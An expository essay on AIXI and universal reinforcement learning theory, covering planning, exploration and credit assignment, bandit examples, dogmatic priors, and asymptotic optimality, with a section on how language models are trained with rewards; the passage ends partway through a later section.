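# Exploration and credit assignment as the hard parts of approximating an optimal agent

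## Planning, exploration and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn to act from rewards. An agent may be a chess program, a robot or a language model working on a programming task. When it acts, its environment (whatever the agent acts on) returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Doing this well requires planning, exploration and credit assignment. Planning means computing good actions from a model of the environment that the agent already has. Exploration means acting to gain experience that the agent lacks. Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward.

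AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that plans, explores and assigns credit as well as its starting beliefs permit. No computer can run it, so real agents can at best approximate it, and it is not obvious in advance which of these three abilities will suffer most.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The formal theory divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the full record of these actions, observations and rewards. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Rewards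 can be rare. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all behaviour, so that the agent rarely succeeds by chance.

A policy is a rule that maps the agent's history so far to its next action, or to the probabilities of its possible next actions. The environment is a rule that maps the history and the latest action to the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Both rules may depend on the whole history, which makes the setting very general. Much of the reinforcement learning literature makes the narrower assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant and the agent can ignore the earlier history.

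The value of a policy is the reward that the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as the expectation of

$$(1-\gamma)\,\left(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The $1-\gamma$ in front is bookkeeping: if every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value.

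When $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts as much as a reward of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, received now. An agent choosing between 0.5 now and 1 in ten steps therefore takes the 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 instead, the delayed reward counts for about 0.90, so the agent waits.

The weights never reach zero, but they soon become negligible. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold nearly all the weight, say 95% of it. For this kind of discounting, it is the smallest integer $H$ with $\gamma^H \le 0.05$, which is 29 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that ignores everything beyond its effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most 0.05.

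If the weight of a reward instead falls as one over the square of its arrival time, the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. At the same 5% tolerance, it is roughly nineteen times the number of steps the agent has already taken. Someone has to choose the discount scheme, and the choice directly affects exploration, because exploring sacrifices reward now for gains that may come later. An agent with a horizon of 29 steps, for example, has no reason to seek a discovery that takes a thousand steps to exploit.

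### One maze, three problems

An agent starts at the entrance of a maze. At the first junction, it can turn left or right. The right-hand corridor leads to a prize worth 1 after forty more moves through bends and side rooms. The left-hand corridor is just as long but ends at a wall.

An agent with a map of the maze only has to plan. It can trace both routes and pick the right one before it takes a step. The search may be long if the maze is large, but it is only computation. Hutter (2003) argues more generally in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that when the environment is fully known and the agent's lifetime is finite, one can find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour. He remarks that this unrealistic assumption "has trivialized everything", meaning that the problem becomes trivial in principle. He notes that unlimited computing power would also make perfect chess trivial,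 but not driving a car, because no one can give the driver a complete description of the road and everyone on it.

Without a map, the agent has to walk down corridors to find out where they lead, and it may have to give up a small reward that it already knows how to get. More computation doesn't help, because the agent lacks the necessary information. According to Leike's thesis, under fairly mild conditions a learning agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but it need not learn the value of actions that it never takes. An agent that always turns left can learn exactly what the left-hand corridor offers and still be badly wrong about the right-hand one. The problem arises even when there is nothing to plan. In a multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, each pull doesn't affect later payouts, but the player still has to decide between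 the machine with the best record and the machine it has hardly tried.

Finally, suppose that the agent, still without a map, reaches the prize by chance after forty-one moves and receives its only reward there. The decisive move was the first turn. If the agent credits only its last few moves, it learns to walk down the final stretch of a corridor that it may never enter again. If it credits all forty-one equally, it will eventually learn that the first turn mattered, but only after enough runs for the effects of the other moves to average out. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the prize moves further from the decisive turn.

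Exploration and credit assignment are hard to separate in most real tasks, but *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) includes problems that isolate each one. The "umbrella" problem isolates credit assignment. Only the first decision affects the outcome, which the agent learns after a long run of irrelevant events. The "deep sea" problem isolates exploration. The agent drops one row at a time through a grid of $N$ rows, moving left or right at each step. It gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time, but each move to the right brings a tiny penalty, so the immediate rewards favor moving left. Planning the route would be easy with a map of the grid, but an agent that moves at random gets the reward with probability $2^{-N}$, about one in a thousand for ten rows and one in $10^{15}$ for fifty.

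One agent in the comparison, DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and explores by acting at random 5% of the time. It did quite well on credit assignment and extremely badly on exploration. A variant called Bootstrapped DQN, which uses estimates of its own uncertainty to guide exploration, did far better on the exploration tests and scored almost the same as DQN on everything else. So a designer can improve one of the two abilities without changing the other.

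The suite also shows that learning over a delay can fail abruptly. In a maze that tests memory, the agent sees a cue at the first step and gets a reward only if its last move matches the cue. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, learned this for corridors of up to 30 steps but did no better than chance in longer ones. Its training procedure passed corrections back through exactly 30 steps. The suite's designers built these toy worlds to separate the problems, so the results cannot show how much each problem matters in tasks that were not designed to do this.

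### AIXI in one formula

The ideal agent has no map either. What it has is a list of every map that a computer could draw. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps and is now at step $k$, Hutter writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

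The expression is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program $q$ represents a possible environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over all programs whose output agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and with the future under consideration. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs that contradict the history. Random environments need no special treatment, since a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them.

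The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts with 1/1024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. Together these weights form AIXI's prior, which is how much weight it gives each possible environment before it has any experience. The prior is a version of Ockham's razor that favors simple environments without ruling out any computable one.

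The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. This version uses a fixed lifetime instead of a discount factor. The rest of the line is the planning, which alternates between a maximum over the agent's next action and a sum over what the environment might return, averaged across the surviving programs, until the end of the agent's lifetime. A chess program searches its tree of moves and replies similarly, but AIXI has to deal with chance and its own ignorance of the environment rather than an opponent.

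A small example shows what the alternation achieves. Suppose AIXI is at the maze junction and only two programs fit its history. One is 10 bits long and puts the prize on the right; the other is 12 bits long and puts it on the left. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI assigns probability 0.8 to the prize being on the right. If it has time for only one attempt, it turns right. If it has time for two, the formula also includes the second choice. If the right-hand corridor is empty, the 10-bit program is ruled out, all the weight goes to the 12-bit program, and the next maximum selects left. The value of the first turn therefore includes the value of what AIXI would learn from it.

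For this reason AIXI has no separate machinery for exploration. It explores when, by its own beliefs, the information will bring more reward later than it gives up now, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it stops exploring once it is certain enough. It also needs no separate step for credit assignment, because an agent with a model can use the model to predict what would have followed from a different first turn. Such an agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy achieves a higher expected reward under the same prior, including the value of learning. This optimality is relative to the agent's beliefs and doesn't guarantee success in the real environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad enough prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

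Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every program, including those that never halt, and no general method can identify which ones those are. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no procedure can produce a series of guesses that converges on its actions. A version that accepts a value within some small margin of the best is limit computable, but this result doesn't bound how long the guesses take to converge. An earlier compromise, Hutter's AIXItl, considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ units of time. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, so allowing programs of 100 bits already pushes it past $10^{30}$ units.

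Much cruder approximations of AIXI can be run. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Hutter himself calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm, and theorists use it as an ideal for measuring how far real agents fall short.

### Learning with a model and without one

AIXI is a model-based agent. It predicts what the environment will do in response to each action and plans by running those predictions forward. In the maze, a model-based learner draws a map as it goes and then searches it. A model-free agent learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, or simply which actions to favour, without building a map. At the junction, it might keep one number for left and one for right and adjust them after every run.

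Most practical reinforcement learning has been model-free, but every agent proven optimal in the general setting was model-based until Kim and Lee published AIQI. AIQI places its prior over predictors of its own future reward, whereas AIXI places its prior over environments. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without simulating anything or looking ahead. If the correct predictor is in its collection, AIQI is guaranteed to perform within a small margin of the best in the long run. It still explores by ignoring its predictions and acting at random with a small fixed probability, so explicit planning seems easier to remove from a universal agent than exploration.

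### How language models come to act

The agents of most interest in 2026 start from a large language model, a neural network that gives probabilities for the next token, a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to assign higher probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. This stage has no rewards, and the model's choices have no consequences. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers to instructions. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing pretraining as a bounded approximation to the predictor inside AIXI, since both amount to compressing a vast range of data. On that view, an agent still needs another source of planning and decision-making.

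Some of it comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check such as a test or a comparison with a known answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto the loop described above. The model is the policy, each new token is an action, and the prompt and the text so far make up the history. The reward is typically zero until the response ends. Because a response has finite length, developers nearly always set the discount factor to 1, which means a success counts in full however late it comes.

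In each round of GRPO, a common training method that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model writes a group of attempts at the same mathematics problem, perhaps sixteen. A checker gives each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that round. Yang and colleagues observe that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, so such rounds are not rare on hard problems.

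Successful attempts also pose a problem, because GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an attempt. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. An easy arithmetic problem takes about 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. A model that acts as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, may go through a hundred turns and several hundred thousand tokens before its attempt is scored. One wrong tool call on the third turn can make the whole attempt fail, and GRPO then penalizes every sensible action after it just as much as the mistake.

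### What is left when planning comes free

AIXI is defined by a search over every possible future to the end of the agent's life, with no limit on computation. Even if a real agent could instantly compute the best action from its model, the model might be wrong, and the agent might never take the action that would correct it. Or the agent might have had the experience it needed but fail to identify which step mattered.

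Credit assignment can mean two different things. Genewein and colleagues list it among the agent's fundamental problems, but they describe it as accepting short-term losses for long-term gains, which an agent with a good model can do by planning. Here the term has the narrower meaning of working out which earlier actions produced a reward, and an agent with no model can't avoid that problem by planning. If we assume that the agent can plan, the question is whether the hard part is getting the right experience or working out what the experience means.

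## How an ideal planner explores and why its prior decides

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI counts what it would learn from an action as one of the action's consequences. How much it explores therefore depends on what it already believes, and with the wrong prior it may not explore at all.

### Planning over future beliefs

A Bayesian planner keeps track of where it is, as an ordinary planner does, and also of what it believes, as a set of weights on the environments it considers possible. An action may change both. Bayes' rule determines how the weights would shift after each possible observation, so before the agent enters a corridor in an unfamiliar maze, it can work out what it would believe and do next if it met a wall. Researchers call a decision problem whose states include the agent's beliefs a Bayes-adaptive decision process. The agent has a complete description of this enlarged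 problem even if it doesn't know the maze, so it can solve the enlarged problem by planning alone.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this treatment of uncertainty to Martin (1967) and Duff (2002), and notes that the resulting policy balances exploring against using what the agent already knows. According to *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023), a Bayesian agent faces no dilemma between the two. The dilemma arises when we measure an agent against the best policy for the true environment, which the agent can't identify. A Bayesian agent ranks policies by their average return over the environments that fit its history, and some policy has the highest average.

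Take a slot machine with two arms. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The new arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the good case probability $p$. One pull settles which it is. With $n$ steps left, an agent that never touches the new arm collects $0.6n$. An agent that tries it once, and afterwards sticks with the better arm, expects

$$p\,n + (1-p)\cdot 0.6\,(n-1).$$

The trial pays when this exceeds $0.6n$, which simplifies to

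$$n > \frac{1.5\,(1-p)}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.1$, the threshold is 13.5 steps. With 14 steps left, trying the new arm has an expected total reward of 8.42, compared with 8.40 for the safe arm. With 13 left, the totals are 7.78 and 7.80, so the agent should stay with the safe arm. At $p = 0.01$, the agent needs at least 149 steps left to justify the trial.

A trial fails with probability $1-p$, and the agent then loses one reward of 0.6. If the trial succeeds, the agent gains 0.4 on every remaining step. The expected gain, $0.4pn$, is the value of information, which is the most reward the agent would give up to learn in advance which kind of arm it has. This value grows with the number of steps left, while the loss from a failed trial stays the same, so a long-lived agent explores more. Waiting only shortens the time in which the agent can use a discovery, so if it tries the new arm at all, it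 does so immediately.

Now suppose the agent has to stay with whichever arm it pulls first. The new arm has an expected total reward of $pn$ and the safe arm $0.6n$, so the choice doesn't depend on $n$. Unless $p$ exceeds 0.6, the agent should refuse to try the new arm whether it has ten steps left or ten billion, because it could never act on what it learned.

Mere suspicion can have the same effect. Let the agent give probability $q$ to the possibility that a bad choice is permanent, independently of how the arm pays. However long it expects to live, a trial can then pay only if

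$$q < \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 7.4% at $p = 0.1$. An agent that is 10% sure of a trap will never pull the new arm. If there is no trap, it will never find out.

Most bandits are harder than this one, because when an arm gives a reward of 1 on some pulls and 0 on others, a single pull isn't enough to show how good it is. The agent has to count successes and failures on every arm. After 100 pulls of a two-armed machine, 176,851 different sets of counts are possible, and with ten arms there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the agent doesn't have to plan over all these combinations, because it can score each arm separately and pull the one with the highest score. The score, known as the Gittins index, is the guaranteed reward per step that the agent would find exactly as attractive as pulling the arm with the option to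 stop at any time.

For the new arm above, with a discount factor of $\gamma$, the index is $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. At $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the index is 0.53, so the agent stays with the safe arm. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 0.92, so the agent tries the new one. The expected payout of a single pull is 0.1 in both cases, and the rest of the index is the value of information. Gittins's result requires that arms don't affect one another and don't change while the agent isn't pulling them. Mazes and traps don't meet these conditions, so in general the agent can't use the index and has to search through its possible beliefs.

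### How looking ahead assigns credit

The same search takes care of credit assignment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the value of an action in terms of the values that come after it. With geometric discounting, their definition reads

$$V(h,a) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid h,a)\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V(h,a,e)\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history, $a$ the action under consideration, $e$ an observation and reward that might follow, $r$ the reward in $e$, and $V(h,a,e)$ the value of carrying on from there.

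Suppose the agent in the maze has a correct map. The formula works backwards from the prize, multiplying its worth by $\gamma$ at each step. Forty steps back, with $\gamma = 0.99$, turning right is worth about 67% as much as an immediate prize, and turning left is worth nothing. The agent has these values before it moves, so it doesn't need to reach the prize first and then work out which of its forty-one moves mattered.

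A Bayesian agent runs this calculation over all the environments it considers possible, so how accurately it credits each action depends on how accurate its beliefs are. If it wrongly believes that the right-hand corridor is deadly, that error will carry back to the credit it gives the first turn.

None of this depends on AIXI's exhaustive search. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own future actions from its past ones. It estimates the value of each possible next action, assuming it will behave as predicted afterward, and takes the best one. That choice usually improves slightly on its predicted behavior and becomes part of the data for the next prediction. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under a technical condition, which they conjecture holds outside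 exotic cases. In their experiments, a practical version of Self-AIXI beat a practical version of AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two. Kim and Lee have since proved a near-optimality result for Self-AIXI without ad hoc assumptions.

So learning can replace much of the planning. But Self-AIXI converges to an agent that acts on AIXI's beliefs, so a bad prior would make both perform badly.

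### The choice of machine

AIXI favors short programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, since a task that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. In AIXI's formula, the universal computer $U$ plays the role of the language. There are infinitely many universal computers, and someone has to choose one. Leike and Hutter asked how badly AIXI can perform if that choice is wrong.

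Their indifference prior applies to an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, $m$. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. They construct a machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment if that step's bit is 1, and passes it on unchanged if the bit is 0. All $2^m$ settings of these bits have the same length, so they get the same weight.

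On this machine, an environment that rewards action 1 at step five has a counterpart of equal weight that rewards action 0 at that step. The two cancel, as do all other such pairs, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. Experience doesn't help, because nothing in the first four steps carries information about the fifth bit. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

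This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. The construction also depends on $m$, so the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime is extended while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is much simpler to construct. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always turn left", and with $\xi$, AIXI's mixture of environments weighted by its ordinary prior. They then construct a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 at that step and every step after, an outcome they call hell.

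They then choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every environment that had some weight in $\xi$ still has some in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a legitimate universal mixture. (The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, Bayes' rule has not changed the ratio of their weights. Normalized to sum to 1, the weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they are about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

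If the agent keeps following $\pi$, then $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about what it will get. If it deviates, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, because values never exceed 1. For a policy with a dismal value of 0.02, the comparison looks like this:

| Next action | Value under $\nu$ (weight 0.9901) | Value under $\xi$ (weight 0.0099) | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
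| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

As long as the agent expects a value above 0.01 from following $\pi$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent therefore stays with a policy worth 0.02 even if another action would in fact bring the maximum reward forever.

No number of left turns can correct the agent's belief. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what the agent observes, and $\nu$ and $\xi$ differ only about what follows a deviation. After a million left turns, all of them predicted well, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favor of hell. A single right turn would settle the question, but the agent calculates that it isn't worth the risk. In the bandit example, a suspicion of 7.4% was enough to rule out a trial at any horizon, and this agent is 99% sure of hell.

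Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, revises the proof to cover classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. The original proof requires the mixture to be in the class because its $\nu$ copies the whole mixture. The revised proof gives every environment a twin that is identical while the agent follows $\pi$ and turns into hell when it doesn't, and moves nearly all of the environment's weight to the twin. A dogmatic prior can trap any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, that considers irreversible environments possible, if we may reweight its beliefs freely.

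With such a prior, an agent can get stuck on any arm of a bandit that has a nonzero expected payout, or in any loop of states that brings some reward. Leike and Hutter also give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct one. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns an average of 1/3 per bit, so a dogmatic AIXI follows it, even though guessing by coin flip would earn an average of 1/2.

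The dogmatic prior is surprisingly close to an ordinary one, even though it may seem like a prior nobody would choose. A common way to compare two machines is to count the extra bits that each needs to run the other's programs. The dogmatic machine needs $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the opposite direction, the extra code has to describe the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which doesn't take much if $\pi$ is as simple as "always turn left". By comparison, the indifference prior's machine needs $m$ extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, or a million bits for an agent that lives for a million steps. A rule that requires the extra code to be short would therefore exclude the indifference prior for long-lived agents but allow many dogmatic priors.

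Making AIXI computable doesn't remove the problem. Hutter's AIXItl follows a program only if it can prove that the program doesn't overstate the reward it will earn. Leike's thesis describes a machine that runs a search for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside every program and would report an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds. But the consistency of arithmetic can't be proved within arithmetic, so AIXItl can't rule out the false report, and it therefore approves no program and never acts.

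### Why a predictor recovers

Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI, uses the same kind of prior but does not have this problem. On any computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Changing the machine changes that length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A poor choice of machine therefore adds some errors at first but does not affect accuracy in the long run.

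The constant can be large, though. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a machine that prints this string if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability above 1/2. Someone who used it to predict the next million tosses of a coin would start with the absurd expectation that they would probably match the string. The first toss that didn't match would rule out the program 0, leaving only the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added at the start.

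The predictor observes that toss whatever it predicted, but what an agent observes depends on what it does. Seven bits of bias therefore causes a predictor to make a few extra mistakes, but can keep an agent away from the best part of its environment forever.

### What happens to "most intelligent" and "optimal"

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

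$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in it. Genewein and colleagues still present this as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound. AIXI reaches the upper bound because the score is its own objective. It maximizes the expected reward under $w$, and $\Upsilon$ is the expected reward under $w$.

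This holds only if the test and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can have a prior that makes it score close to the minimum on the test. A lookup table can copy the worst possible behavior for as many steps as matter under discounting, so some computable policy scores close to the minimum. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI will imitate it and score almost as badly.

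AIXI can also score badly because of how the test weights environments. Suppose AIXI stays the same, but the test puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any policy that starts with a different action scores close to 1. By a similar argument, every computable policy gets nearly the top score on some version of the test, including, as Leike and Hutter point out, a policy that does nothing.

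Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee doesn't depend on the machine, but every policy has it. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, there must be a point at which the two have seen the same history and choose differently. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's choice and 0 forever for anything else, so the rival does worse there. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has enough of them to prevent any rival from dominating it. Each needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality remains trivial even if the theory is restricted to simpler environments.

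In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike concludes in his thesis that AIXI is instead "a *relative* theory of intelligence", dependent on the prior. That seems right as a statement about what anyone had proved. But the constructions are adversarial, so they show that some universal priors cripple AIXI without settling whether a prior that someone might reasonably choose would.

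### Attempts to rescue the prior

If some machines are natural and others contrived, one could insist on a natural one. Müller tried to make this distinction precise by proposing that contrived machines should be hard to imitate. In his example, the doctored machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the doctored one. So he imagined a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whatever machine those bits make it imitate. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine is.

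The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructed a sequence of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the sequence may never leave. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but he also found a deeper obstacle. One can always rename a machine's output strings, and nothing in the mathematics favors one set of names over another. He argues that some ambiguity of this kind will remain in any definition of simplicity that doesn't refer to a machine. Requiring short translations to and from a trusted machine doesn't help, since someone still has to choose that machine.

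Restricting the environments works better. If the agent considers only ergodic decision processes with finitely many states, it keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so hell is impossible. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent in this setting eventually performs as well as possible if its effective horizon also grows without limit. The growing horizon matters because exploring such an environment thoroughly takes a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. An agent that looks 299 steps ahead would need more than its entire horizon for this, while an agent that looks 100,000 steps ahead would need only about 1%.

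Both conditions matter. In an ergodic environment, a wrong turn can still lead to 10,000 steps of zero reward, and an agent planning with $\gamma = 0.99$ can't tell this from hell. Leike therefore notes in his thesis that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent again if its horizon is bounded. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon bounded, and Catt and colleagues remark that there may not yet be any widely recognized class of environments where the guarantee holds under such discounting. The agent must also rule out irreversible environments from the start, which AIXI can't do because its prior covers every computable environment.

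An extremely short horizon also helps, at least in prediction tasks. An agent with a long horizon values the earlier policy, which gets every third bit right, at about 1/3 and sticks with it. An agent that cares only about the next reward values the policy separately at each step. Once it has seen enough to know that the policy's next answer will be wrong, it assigns almost no value to following the policy. It then tries the other answer, gets its reward and discovers that there is no hell. Leike and Hutter write that such an agent is so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it". But it is useless for tasks that require patience. In the two-armed bandit with one step left, the agent tries the new arm only if $p$ exceeds 0.6, the same condition as when the choice is permanent.

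Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI at the University of Waterloo, questions whether this is a defect. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues that a choice of machine always encodes some knowledge, and that an agent's refusal to explore when it expects exploration to do harm is "a reasonable feature not a bug". He adds that the agent's predictions still become accurate for the history it experiences, so its designers can correct its mistaken beliefs by supplying a history in which someone took the actions it avoids.

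This is the strongest reply, and the mathematics partly supports it. A record of one right turn followed by any reward would reduce the weight of $\nu$ to zero. Leike's thesis observes that a Bayesian agent can learn enough to act well if some other policy does the exploring. But the designers have to know what the agent is wrong about. The dogmatic prior works for any computable $\pi$, including one that first repeats every action in the supplied history and then turns left forever, so no fixed set of records can correct every dogmatic prior. And if the records do contain the right actions, someone else had to take them, so exploration is still needed.

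Wyeth also changed his mind about whether a natural prior could do similar damage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be "malign". Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might try to manipulate anyone who makes predictions with the prior. In his essay, Wyeth originally rejected this argument as weak. In a later note he calls it plausible, but needlessly complicated as an example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

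Later papers on universal agents concede that guarantees are hard to obtain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universality makes objective optimality difficult to prove, since an agent meant for a vast range of environments can't rely on the usual simplifying assumptions. Catt and colleagues acknowledge the problems with Bayes optimality but maintain that it is widely regarded as the best criterion available.

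Researchers who build Bayesian agents for narrower tasks can choose the prior with exploration in mind. It can be optimistic or pessimistic about unfamiliar states, as *Bayesian Exploration Networks* points out, or it can represent the worst case. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that learn from a fixed dataset before they act. The Bayesian versions treat an action missing from the data as uncertain, whereas a dogmatic agent would treat it as almost certainly fatal. They can therefore still judge the action worth trying and revise their beliefs from the result. Nobody has found an equally principled way to set the attitude toward unfamiliar states and actions in a prior over all computable environments, so some theorists add exploration by rule and accept that the resulting agent is no longer Bayes-optimal.

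## Whether any agent can learn to act optimally in every environment

An agent that explores by rule gives up rewards that it should take according to its own beliefs. Whether this helps depends on the real environment, so theorists need a standard that doesn't refer to anyone's prior. The usual standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually act about as well as an agent in the same position that knows the environment.

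### The strong and weak standards

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $h_{<t}$ the history before step $t$. Let $V^*_\mu$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point, and $V^\pi_\mu$ the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class under consideration,

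$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap tends to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

If chance is involved, the condition must hold with probability 1. Both versions measure the agent from its current situation, however it got there. An agent that has entered a trap, where every action is equally bad, therefore has a gap of zero and counts as optimal.

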